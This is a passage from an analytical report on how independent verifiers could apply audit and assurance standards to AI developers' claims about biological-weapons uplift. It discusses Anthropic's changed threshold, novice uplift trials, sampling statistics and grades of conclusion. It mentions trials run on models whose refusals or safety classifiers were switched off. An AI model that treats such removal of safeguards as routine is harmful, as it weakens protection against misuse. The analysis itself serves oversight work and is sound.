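The verifier decides how much weight to give each mark of suitable criteria, and criteria that suit a regulator may not suit the public (A47). The verifier can presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, provided they are relevant to users' needs (A49). This presumption does not cover criteria that a developer designs for its own trial. Ideally, the intended users or the engaging party will acknowledge that such criteria suit the users'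 purposes (A50). If the developer is the engaging party, its acknowledgement adds little, so the verifier should seek one from the legislators.

### Rewriting "the model is safe"

Vague descriptions of expectations and judgements of one person's experiences are not suitable criteria (A46). "The model is safe" is too vague because one verifier might count how often the model refuses dangerous questions while another measures uplift. A biologist's report that they tried the model for an afternoon and found it unhelpful is a judgement of one person's experience.

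Published thresholds can be too vague to support assurance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but the policy does not define how much help is significant. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That flexibility may be sensible for managing risk, but a verifier would need more exact criteria to give assurance that a model was below the threshold.

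A checkable version of the developer's claim might read: "In March 2026, we gave a fixed set of laboratory tasks to 100 adults with no laboratory training. Of the 50 who used version 2.1 of our model with its refusals removed, 30% succeeded. Of the 50 who used internet search without AI, 20% succeeded."

| Part of the statement | Wording in the invented case | What readers could not tell without it |
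|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with no laboratory training | Whether the result covers students or experts |
| Comparison | Internet search without AI | Whether the other group used a rival model |
| Margin | 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30% | How large the effect was and where it started |
| Model version | Version 2.1 with refusals removed | Whether the result applies to the model now on sale |
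| Date | March 2026 | Whether newer models or tools have overtaken the result |

The rewritten statement also drops "no more than", because the trial is too small to support that claim about novices in general. The observed difference was 10 points, but with 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the data are also compatible with a much larger effect. With groups of this size, the whole interval would have been below 10 points only if the novices using the model had done worse than the others. If the success rates had been 20% and 25%, keeping the interval below 10 points would have required more than 530 people in each group.

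The developer can therefore report the observed difference with its interval, or run a much larger trial and keep the upper limit. If a verifier accepts "no more than 10 points" without establishing which meaning the developer intended, it risks giving a clean conclusion that most readers would misunderstand.

### Anthropic's change to its novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic's documents largely support The Next Web's account of how the company reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. They also contain a finding that could pass or fail depending on how the threshold is worded.

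In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described the danger as moderately resourced actors, such as expert-backed teams, making new weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to already well-resourced actors. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3 of its policy "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the changelog.

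Under the new wording, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, the test is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need. In the footnotes' examples, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, the specialists number in the hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

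These details make the new threshold easier to apply consistently. It covers a wider range of damage, including damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the February report referred to damage far beyond that. But it counts a narrower range of help, because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing a specialist.

The difference mattered for Claude Mythos 5, released the following month. In its system card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also found that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. In an early version of the card, the summary says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On an ordinary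 reading, that finding would meet the older test, which The Next Web reported as whether a model can "significantly help" such actors, unless the weapons fell short of the older standard of damage. Under the newer test, a model can have the same finding and still not cross the threshold.

Anthropic considers the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, where Anthropic argues that its past reasons for finding models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. That is plausible for a model that gave expert teams no real uplift. But a model that cannot replace a specialist may still help significantly, so a pass under the new wording does not imply a pass under the old wording.

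In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts AI substituting for scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new threshold covers only that route. thezvi also argues that developers should need much stronger grounds to relax a rule when a decision under it is pending. The documents do not show that Anthropic changed the wording to let Mythos 5 pass. Although the model passed, Anthropic responded to the risk by adding filters to the general-release version to restrict advanced biology research.

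Even under the new wording, evaluators could weigh the same evidence differently. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using AI and asked each pair to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with general microbiologists outperformed all three pairs with plant disease specialists. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might reach the threshold, but gave more weight to the model's weakness at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. It also thought the model might already be able to substitute for world-class experts in a few areas.

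If such a threshold has changed since the last report, the verifier should ask the developer to state the result under both the old and new wordings. The verifier should also be wary of reporting only that Mythos 5 "does not cross the threshold", because omitting the finding about expert teams would be selective framing.

### When the criteria are themselves hazardous

Users need access to the criteria to understand how the developer measured the subject (A51). The developer can publish them, set them out clearly in its statement, or have the verifier include them in the report. Some criteria need no explanation, such as measuring time in hours. But publishing a set of biology tasks could help an attacker.

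The developer can safely disclose much of the material, including its definition of a novice, the time limit, the number of tasks, the range of possible scores and the graders' qualifications. The hazard is mainly in the tasks and the detailed marking rubric.

A verifier's argument that those are measuring instruments rather than criteria would be weak for a biology trial, because laboratory skill has no common unit. Someone who knows what a kilogram is can understand a parcel's weight without inspecting the scales, but a 30% success rate means little to readers who do not know how hard the tasks were.

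One answer is to publish the threshold and withhold the tasks. Readers can then see the limit and the result, but they have to trust the verifier that the tasks were relevant. The developer can reduce this reliance by reporting how well experts did. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic reported a score of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can tell from these figures that the questions are hard and that the model beat the experts, without seeing any of the questions. The verifier could also approve a few harmless sample tasks for publication after checking that they are about as difficult as the real ones.

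Another answer is to show the criteria only to named users, which the IAASB allows when criteria are relevant only to a specific purpose (A52). Its examples are contract terms and criteria that an industry association shares with its members. The report must alert readers to the restriction, and the verifier may limit who can use or receive the report. A few legislators with security clearance could then study the tasks with their own scientific advisers and question the verifier. The public would learn only whether those legislators were satisfied or worried, and the legislators could not fully explain why. If they cited the report in a debate, it would influence people outside its intended users.

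The third answer is to have a second expert body approve the criteria. Its review could catch irrelevant tasks or a biased marking scheme, and would carry more weight if the legislators chose the body. But approval shows only that experts consider the criteria suitable, and does not make them available to users. Criteria reviewed in secret also would not qualify for the presumption of suitability that the IAASB gives to criteria issued by recognised bodies through a transparent process. The public would have to trust another institution without learning any more about what the tasks measure.

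The best arrangement for public understanding is probably to publish everything except the hazardous tasks and rubric, add expert scores and safe examples, and have a body chosen by the legislature approve what remains secret. It is doubtful whether this meets paragraph 24 for a report addressed to the public, because ISAE 3000 has no exception for dangerous criteria. A verifier could defend a claim of compliance more easily if it named only people who can see the full criteria as intended users. It could still publish an explanation for everyone else, as long as it did not present it as assurance to the public.

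### Access to evidence and a rational purpose

The verifier can accept the engagement only if it expects to obtain the evidence it needs. It can first ask the developer to acknowledge responsibility for providing all relevant information the developer knows of, any further material the verifier requests, and unrestricted access to staff (A54). If a contractor ran the trial, the verifier should also find out whether the developer can make the contractor hand over its records.

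Sometimes the evidence does not exist in usable form. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off Anthropic's biological filters for contractor chats also turned off the logging of flagged traffic. Anyone checking that period later had to go back to the raw transcripts. A verifier asked about a developer's filters should find out what the system recorded before agreeing to report.

The verifier must refuse an engagement if it expects the engaging party's terms to prevent it from reaching any conclusion, unless a law requires it to accept (26). For example, a developer might offer the summary results but no participant records. Obstacles that appear after the work begins may lead to a modified conclusion.

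To pass the rational purpose test, an engagement must make sense for the people meant to rely on it. For limited assurance, the verifier must also expect to reach a meaningful level of assurance. Relevant questions include who chose the criteria, how much room for bias the criteria leave, what the statement excludes and why, and whether the report is likely to reach people other than its intended users (A56). An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria.

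The verifier must also consider whether the engaging party wants to attach the verifier's name to the subject inappropriately. Suppose the developer wants a report on one novice trial so it can announce at launch that independent experts have found its model safe. The verifier could ask to approve the announcement as a condition of accepting the work. If the developer refuses, the verifier should decline, even if the 10-point figure is correct.

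## Choosing the level of assurance and working out what it is worth

A verifier and the party that engages it agree on a level of assurance before the work starts. To choose one, they need some idea of how much each level reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion. Auditors have a simple formula for this. It helps a verifier compare plans of work, though it cannot produce a true probability for a finding about AI and biological risk.

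### The risk formula

The IAASB divides engagement risk into three parts (A12). Inherent risk is the chance that the statement would be materially wrong if the developer had no checks. Control risk is the chance that the developer's checks fail to prevent or correct such an error. Detection risk, the only part the verifier directly influences, is the chance that the verifier's work then misses the error.

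ISAE 3000 does not combine these parts in a formula, but financial auditors often multiply them:

engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose, using invented inputs, that the verifier puts inherent risk at 0.5 because the groups were small and the graders had to use judgement. It puts control risk at 0.6, which means the developer's checks would miss 60% of material errors. Before the verifier does any work, the chance that the statement is materially wrong is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

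Here, an engagement risk of 5% stands for reasonable assurance and 20% for limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.17, so the verifier must catch about five in every six material errors. For limited assurance, detection risk can be as high as 0.20 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67, so the verifier needs to catch only about one in three.

The difference in work can be large. Suppose that the developer wrongly marked one of the 100 attempts, that this error makes "no more than 10" false, and that the verifier's biologists would recognise it if they re-marked that attempt. Re-marking 34 attempts chosen at random gives a 34% chance of finding the error, which is enough to meet the 20% target. Meeting the 5% target requires re-marking 84.

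A verifier can also divide detection risk between different kinds of work. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, multiplies the risk that analytical procedures and similar tests miss an error by the risk that detailed testing also misses it. If questions and comparisons would miss two thirds of material errors in the developer's trial, the verifier can meet the 20% target without re-marking any attempts. To meet the 5% target, the verifier must also re-mark enough attempts to catch three quarters of the errors that the questions and comparisons missed.

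Questions and comparisons are unlikely to work that well on a biology trial. ICAEW warns that analytical procedures may be unpersuasive for non-financial information, and gives the example of a carbon footprint that one person calculated on a spreadsheet. There may be no research on how such figures relate to other data, so the verifier has little to compare them with. A developer's first trial with novices has the same problem. If questions and comparisons would miss 90% of material errors, the verifier has to re-mark some attempts even to meet the 20% target.

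The verifier also has to justify setting control risk at 0.6. The PCAOB expects auditors to set control risk below the maximum only if they have evidence that the controls work. In limited assurance, verifiers often gather evidence without testing controls (A13). A verifier that has not tested the developer's checks should set control risk at 1, which lowers the permitted detection risk from 0.67 to 0.40 for the 20% target and from 0.17 to 0.10 for the 5% target. In the example with one wrongly marked attempt, the verifier would have to re-mark 60 attempts instead of 34 to meet the 20% target.

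### The chance that a cleared statement is wrong

If the engagement risk is 5%, the chance that a statement with a clean conclusion is wrong is higher than 5%. Engagement risk is the number of wrong statements that verifiers clear, as a share of all the statements they examine, including those they reject. Those wrong statements make up a larger share of the cleared statements alone. The table shows what happens to 1,000 statements like the developer's, assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct one.

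| Out of 1,000 statements | 5% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|
| Materially wrong before the verifier's work | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong, and the verifier finds the error | 250 | 100 |
| Wrong, and the verifier clears the statement | 50 | 200 |
| Correct, and the verifier clears the statement | 700 | 700 |
| All cleared statements | 750 | 900 |
| Share of cleared statements that are wrong | 6.7% | 22% |

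Without a verifier, 30% of the statements would be wrong. On these inputs, a clean conclusion reduces the chance that a statement is wrong to 22% at the lower level of assurance and 6.7% at the higher level. If the verifier also rejected a tenth of the correct statements by mistake, these figures would rise to 24% and 7.4%.

The value of a clean conclusion depends heavily on the starting risk of error. If a verifier catches five in six material errors and 10% of statements were wrong to begin with, 1.8% of the statements it clears are wrong. If 60% were wrong to begin with, 20% of those it clears are wrong. A clean conclusion is therefore worth less when the developer is careless, even if the verifier works just as hard.

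Auditors do not always intend the inputs as real frequencies. In one example, the PCAOB sets inherent risk at 1, the maximum. If control risk is also 1, the formula allows a detection risk of 5% for a 5% target. This is a cautious way to plan because the auditor relies only on its own tests. Taken literally, however, these inputs would mean that every statement was wrong before the audit, and therefore every cleared statement was wrong too.

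The 5% and 20% targets are also invented, because the standards set no percentage for either level and assurance is not ordinarily quantifiable (A4). PCAOB uses 5% only as an illustration and warns that the formula leaves out some relevant factors. According to the IAASB, considering the risks is a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement (A13). AI biology trials also have no record of past statements from which to estimate the starting 30%. A verifier can use the formula to check whether a plan is too thin, but should not report "6.7%" as a measurement, whatever the merits of probabilities as a public scale.

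### What a clean sample can show

Sampling is one part of the work where a verifier can calculate the uncertainty. Suppose the graders scored each of the 100 attempts on 40 separate steps, which gives 4,000 records. The verifier rescores a random sample of them and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the bad records.

If a share *p* of the records is wrong, the chance that *n* random records are all correct is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. The bound is about 14% after 20 records, 5% after 59 and 1% after 299. Dividing 3 by the number of records gives nearly the same answers for the larger samples.

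Auditors use similar arithmetic. In a PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate departures from a control in up to 5% of cases. The auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low if a sample of 60 contains no departures, and too high if it contains two or more. Even one departure in a sample of 59 raises the upper bound from 5% to about 8%.

Even with a low bound on the error rate, the headline figure may be wrong. With a bound of 1%, as many as 40 of the 4,000 records could be wrong, and a few of those could determine whether someone passed. The PCAOB advises auditors to examine every item for which sampling risk is unacceptable, including items that could reach the tolerable error by themselves. Each pass or fail in the developer's trial fits that description. The verifier should therefore check the pass or fail decision for all 100 attempts and use sampling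 only for the detailed scores.

The calculation also requires that every record have a chance of being drawn, which may conflict with the developer's security rules. A developer might remove the most hazardous records before the verifier draws the sample. The bound would then cover only the remaining records, and the removed ones might be those in which the model helped most.

The PCAOB has a useful rule for items that an auditor selects but cannot examine. The auditor considers whether its view would change if those items were wrong, and if so, looks for other evidence. Suppose the developer withholds the records of three novices in the model group whom it counted as failures. If all three had succeeded, the model group would have 18 successes instead of 15, and the difference between the groups would be 16 percentage points instead of 10. The verifier could not clear the statement without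 learning more about those three attempts.

### What checking the records cannot find

An auditor can examine every item and still miss a material error if the test does not suit the purpose. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts a company has recorded will not reveal debts it failed to record. Similarly, a verifier could re-score all 4,000 records of a biology trial and find them accurate without discovering that the tasks were too hard or that the novices used the model badly.

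A published trial shows how this can happen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. One group had the internet without AI, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

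The trial had many features that a verifier would look for. The researchers registered their plan in advance, used a tamper-evident method to assign people to groups, and hid those assignments from the staff who assessed the samples. They lowered one success threshold after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group. A verifier checking the records might well find nothing wrong.

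Even so, the trial gives only weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled success or cut it by about three quarters. They later calculated that a trial like theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

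The same counts look much more reassuring in percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −10 to +7 points, so a developer would have statistical support for claiming "no more than 10 percentage points", and a verifier could confirm every record behind the claim. Yet the data would be compatible with a model that more than doubles novices' success.

The novices may also have got less out of the models than a more skilled user would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Using the models more did not predict success in the one task where the researchers could test this, so how people used them may have mattered more than how much. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case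 risk, partly because models, tools and users' skills are changing.

To find this kind of weakness, a verifier has to look outside the trial's records. The PCAOB gives a comparable example, in which an auditor looking for sales that a company never recorded can start from the shipping documents, where those sales will appear. For a biology trial, the verifier could ask specialists in using AI to give the same model the same tasks. If the specialists get much better answers than the novices did, the trial probably understates what a determined person could achieve. The verifier should also read the novices' conversations to see whether they gave up early or asked poor questions.

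### Showing that an ability exists and showing that it is absent

A positive opinion that a model has a dangerous ability is usually easier to support than an opinion that it lacks one. If a developer states that its model can solve a certain kind of problem, one documented success may be enough. The verifier can read the transcript, have a biologist check the answer and ask the developer to repeat the run. A statement that the model cannot solve such problems also covers untested prompts, tools and users.

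One success can't establish uplift, because uplift is a difference between people with the model and people without it. But a large effect can still be clear. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), so even the low end of the interval is well above 1, the value for no effect.

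A weakness in a trial can affect a finding of uplift differently from a finding of no uplift. If the novices in that study used the models poorly, better users would probably have gained even more, so the conclusion that uplift exists would stand. But a trial that found no uplift may have missed it if its novices used the models poorly.

Claims that an ability exists can also be wrong or too broad. The test answers might have been in the model's training data, or the comparison group might have lacked resources that ordinary people have. In the computer-based study, novices with AI did no better on one set of long-form virology questions, scoring 0.534 against 0.582 for those without it. A developer could not claim from the overall result that the model helps with every kind of task, and would need separate evidence for work in a physical laboratory. Still, a verifier can investigate most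 of these problems by examining completed tests.

When a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, the verifier has to ask how likely the test was to reveal that ability if it existed. Suppose someone thought, before the trial by Hong and colleagues, that there was a 30% chance that the models doubled the odds of success and a 70% chance that they had no effect. If a trial with a 36% chance of detecting the doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm finds no significant difference, the 30% falls only to about 22%. A verifier that checked every record and found no mistakes would confirm that the result was genuine, but would not make the trial more sensitive.

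Other results from the same trial suggest that the models gave some help. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step than people without it. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, though the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. A developer could truthfully say that its model had not raised the completion rate, but these results would not support a claim that it gave novices no help.

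Developers themselves have found it hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough uplift to require its ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger protections in its safety policy, so it released the model with them. A verifier could give a positive opinion that the developer had put the safeguards in place, which is a fact about the past, without deciding whether the model needed them.

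Anthropic's conclusions that its recent models fall short of the novel-weapons threshold are harder to support because they are claims of absence. When MCNAIR reviewed the conclusion on Mythos 5.1, the newest automated test for that threshold that it knew of came from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May 2026. If Opus 4.8 had shown the ability in an old test, that evidence would still stand, but a newer model may fail to show it because the test does not reach the model's new abilities.

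The verifier could give reasonable assurance on a statement limited to the trial's results, namely that 30% of the novices succeeded with the model and 20% without it. It could not honestly give reasonable assurance that the model offers novices no dangerous help. It should not give limited assurance on that broader claim either, because "nothing has come to our attention" would mean that the verifier saw no fault with a developer that had itself detected no dangerous ability. Readers could easily take that as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

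### Deciding which level is enough

To judge whether the consequences of an error are grave enough to require reasonable assurance (A7), one can ask whether a clean limited-assurance conclusion should change what users do.

Suppose legislators are deciding whether to relax a safeguard based on the developer's statement, and they judge that relaxing it because of a false statement would be ten times as bad as keeping it unnecessarily. They should then relax it only if the chance that the statement is wrong is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. With the invented inputs used earlier, that chance is 30% without a verifier, 22% after limited assurance and 6.7% after reasonable assurance, so only reasonable assurance would justify relaxing the safeguard.

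If a false statement would be 100 times as harmful, the limit falls to about 1%, so even 6.7% is too high. The verifier would have to miss no more than about 2% of material errors, which is much stricter than the 5% target requires. The IAASB allows for a stricter limit because what counts as an acceptably low risk depends on "the circumstances of the engagement". Biological weapons could cause far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard, so legislators should not assume that every reasonable assurance report is strong enough for their decision.

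Limited assurance can still be useful for decisions that are easy to reverse. Legislators might use it to decide whether to question the developer at a hearing or pay for a larger trial. If the report later proves wrong, they have lost some time and money but have not removed a protection.

The parties may not move from reasonable to limited assurance when evidence is missing (A59), but the formula shows why they might be tempted to. Suppose the developer refuses to release the participants' logs, leaving the verifier able to catch only half of all material errors. Engagement risk is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. That misses the 5% target for reasonable assurance but meets the 20% target for limited assurance, so relabelling the work might look harmless.

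But the refusal may be a warning sign. If the verifier therefore raises the starting risk from 30% to 60%, engagement risk becomes 30%, and 43% of the statements cleared in such cases would be wrong. Allowing the change would also reward the refusal, since a developer could obtain a clean conclusion at the lower level by withholding evidence that might have prevented one at the higher level. The rule applies even when the developer has a good reason. If a government classified the logs halfway through the work, the verifier would still lack the evidence and would have to address this openly in its report or withdraw.

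The ban covers only changes to an agreed engagement, so a developer that does not intend to release the logs might avoid it by asking for limited assurance from the start. The verifier must then consider any significant limits on its work when deciding whether the engagement has a rational purpose (A56). Readers of a limited assurance report on a biosecurity finding should ask who chose that level and whether the developer had already decided to withhold some of the evidence.

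Splitting the developer's claim between the two levels (A2) may suit a biology trial better than using a single level, because the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the claim than for others. The claim might be split as follows.

| Part of the claim | Main evidence | Level the verifier could aim for |
|---|---|---|
| The success rates were 30% and 20% | A complete set of records, with all 100 attempts re-marked | Reasonable |
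| Participants used version 2.1 with its refusals removed | System logs and a repeat of some prompts | Reasonable |
| Nobody in the internet group used AI | Network logs and questions to participants | Limited, because people could have used AI at home |
| The model gives novices no dangerous help | The trial and specialists' attempts to get better answers | Neither |

Assurance for the internet group is set at the limited level because it is hard to keep participants from using AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional AI use in an exit survey. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions, but similar exclusions might do so in a trial where a few results decide the headline figure.

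Separate conclusions about the parts of a claim do not necessarily provide strong assurance on the whole. Suppose the headline figure depends on four parts, and each has an independent 6.7% chance of being wrong after the verifier clears it. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 24%. The PCAOB addresses a similar problem in financial audits by saying that the error an auditor can tolerate in part of an account should ordinarily be smaller than in the whole account, because errors in different parts can combine.

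Splitting a claim also lets the developer advertise the easy parts. It could announce that it had obtained reasonable assurance on its biology trial when that assurance covered only the success rates and the model version. The verifier should agree to a split only if the developer will always present the conclusions together.

### Who sets the level

Under ISAE 3000, the verifier and the engaging party agree on the level of assurance, but users such as banks and regulators can also require an assurance engagement for a particular purpose (A18). A law can require the appointment of a verifier, give the verifier power to see records, and make it report directly to a minister, the legislature or the public if the company tries to limit its work (A58). For a withheld biosecurity finding, these powers could matter as much as the level of assurance, because a verifier that depends on the developer's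 consent may not get the evidence it needs for reasonable assurance.

The European Union has set the level of assurance for sustainability reports by law. Under its earlier rules, the European Commission had to adopt standards for limited assurance by 1 October 2026. It could then adopt standards for reasonable assurance by 1 October 2028, after assessing whether this was feasible for auditors and companies. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), dated 24 February, moved the first deadline to 1 July 2027 and dropped the planned reasonable assurance standards. The stated reason was to avoid raising companies' assurance costs.

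The Commission is now working out what limited assurance will involve. It opened a consultation on 12 November 2026 that runs until 18 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). A committee of European audit regulators has advised the Commission on adapting an international standard. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on limited assurance standard* describes its purpose as gathering evidence and views for the legal act that will contain the standards.

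The EU's decision is a poor guide to the right level of assurance for AI and biological weapons. The EU was setting a rule for companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which would have to pay for assurance on each report. Cost should matter less here because few developers test for biological weapons uplift, and an error could harm far more people than the developer and its investors.

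The decision shows that a plan to begin with limited assurance and strengthen it later can be dropped. The EU had a date for considering reasonable assurance, but legislators removed it before the standards for limited assurance were ready. Legislators who accept limited assurance on a developer's first biology trial because verifiers are inexperienced could later face the same pressure over costs. The commitment would be firmer if the original law required reasonable assurance from a fixed date, although a later legislature could still repeal that requirement.

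The same directive would also let companies leave out trade secrets, classified information and some material that could endanger people's security, but it describes these omissions as "subject to assurance". The European Union appears to expect the assurance provider to consider whether a company was entitled to leave the information out. A law on AI biosecurity findings could make that duty explicit and have the verifier check the developer's reason for each omission as well as the figure it published.

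## Reporting problems: qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

A verifier that has agreed on a level of assurance may still be unable to give a clean conclusion. It may find an error the developer refuses to correct, or it may not get the evidence it needs. Financial auditors report such problems with a small set of grades, which ISAE 3000 also uses.

### The four grades and how to choose between them

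An unmodified conclusion accepts the statement without reservation. A qualified conclusion accepts it "except for" a problem that the report describes. An adverse conclusion rejects the statement. In a disclaimer, the verifier declines to give a conclusion because it lacks enough evidence.

Under IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, the choice between a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer depends on whether the auditor knows of a material error or lacks the evidence to tell whether there is one, and on whether the effects, or possible effects, are pervasive. Paragraphs 74 and 75 of ISAE 3000 lead to the same three outcomes.

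| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has found an error | Qualified | Adverse |
| The verifier lacks evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

An effect is pervasive if it reaches beyond specific parts of the statement, or if it is confined to parts that make up a substantial proportion of it. A problem with disclosures is also pervasive if the disclosures are fundamental to users' understanding. The Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps this definition.

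The definition leaves little room for a qualified conclusion on a short statement. If the developer states only that its model raised novices' success by 10 percentage points, a material error in that figure affects the whole statement, so the conclusion will usually be adverse. If a longer statement also covered the time participants took, the verifier could accept the success rates and make an exception for the times.

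A qualified opinion must state its exception clearly and forcefully, so the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the American standard on these opinions, rules out phrases such as "subject to". When evidence is missing, the exception must also refer to the possible effects on the figures, not the auditor's difficulties. Legislators who read "except for the possible effects of the missing logs on the reported times" would know which figure to doubt, which they could not learn from "except for our limited access to the logs".

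A verifier cannot use a disclaimer to avoid reporting a problem it has found. The PCAOB does not allow an auditor to disclaim an opinion because it believes the accounts contain material errors. Under ISAE 3000, if a verifier lacks some evidence but also knows of a material misstatement, its report must clearly describe both (76).

### Why the grade is separate from the level of assurance

The level of assurance reflects how much work the verifier planned to do, and the grade reflects how that work turned out. The table adapts the IAASB's sample wording to the invented case.

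| Grade | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | "In our opinion, the developer's statement is fairly stated." | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer's statement is not fairly stated." |
| Qualified | "In our opinion, except for the effect of the error in the reported times, the statement is fairly stated." | "Except for the effect of the error in the reported times, nothing has come to our attention…" |
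| Adverse | "Because of the marking errors, the developer's statement is not fairly stated." | The same |
| Disclaimer | "Because of the missing records, we do not express a conclusion." | The same |

An adverse conclusion reads the same at both levels of assurance because the verifier has established that the statement is wrong, so the limited-assurance wording "nothing has come to our attention" no longer applies. A disclaimer also reads the same at both levels because the verifier has obtained neither kind of assurance. A reasonable-assurance conclusion qualified by one small exception may tell readers more than a clean limited-assurance conclusion, so they should not rank reports by type of conclusion alone.

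The grade also does not show how dangerous the model is. Suppose the developer's safety policy sets a limit of 10 points, and the developer states that its model exceeded it by 6. Under paragraph 77, the verifier would normally give a qualified or adverse conclusion about whether the model met the limit. But if the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on the developer's statement, the verifier gives a clean one, because the statement is accurate, and must add a paragraph drawing attention to the admitted breach.

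### Drawing attention without changing the conclusion

An emphasis of matter paragraph directs readers to something already in the statement that is fundamental to understanding it, and makes clear that the conclusion remains clean (73). CAQ's *Auditor Reporting COVID-19 Considerations* (2020) gives the example of a company that has properly disclosed substantial doubt about whether it can stay in business, where management's plans reduce the risk. The auditor accepts the accounts but may add the paragraph so that readers don't miss the disclosure.

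In the invented case, the developer might disclose that its groups were small and that the results are also compatible with a much larger effect. The verifier could draw attention to that disclosure in an emphasis of matter, which may refer only to information in the statement. If the developer had left the disclosure out, the verifier would have to ask the developer to add it, and modify its conclusion if the omission was material and the developer refused.

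ISAE 3000 has a separate "other matter" paragraph for information that is not in the statement but helps users understand the engagement or the report. A verifier might use one to explain that it read all the tasks under security restrictions and that the public cannot see them.

### Evidence kept from the public and evidence kept from the verifier

A verifier that has read every task and record can give a clean conclusion even if nobody else will see them. If the verifier itself is denied evidence and cannot get enough in some other way, this creates a scope limitation (A156), and it must qualify its conclusion, disclaim or withdraw (66).

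A scope limitation can arise without any wrongdoing by the developer. The IAASB lists accidents, such as destroyed documents, and problems of timing, such as a physical process that ended before the verifier arrived (A155). ISA 705 gives the example of authorities seizing a company's records indefinitely. A developer's refusal to give the verifier access is also a scope limitation, even when it has good security reasons.

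The reason matters more when the verifier decides how far to trust the developer. Under ISA 705, if management restricts an audit in a way that is likely to lead to a modified opinion, the auditor must ask it to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor takes the matter to those who oversee management and looks for other evidence. The restriction may also change the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. The PCAOB is stricter about the outcome. If a client's restrictions significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

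If the criteria require a developer to disclose evidence and the developer withholds it from the public, the omission is a misstatement and can lead to a modified conclusion, even if the verifier has seen everything. For financial audits, ISA 705 requires the auditor to describe the nature of the missing information and, where practicable, to publish it unless a law forbids this. It makes no exception for information that is dangerous but legal to publish. The criteria for a biology trial should therefore specify from the start which details the developer may withhold.

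Under GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, which covers US government audits, auditors who are permitted to leave information out of a report should disclose the omission and explain the circumstances. They should also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper practices, and revise the report if readers might draw the wrong conclusion.

### Four outcomes for the developer's trial

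Suppose the developer states that 15 of 50 novices succeeded with the model and 10 of 50 with internet search, a difference of 10 percentage points. It adds that the successful novices in the model group took a median of six hours. A verifier working at the reasonable level could give this statement any of the four grades.

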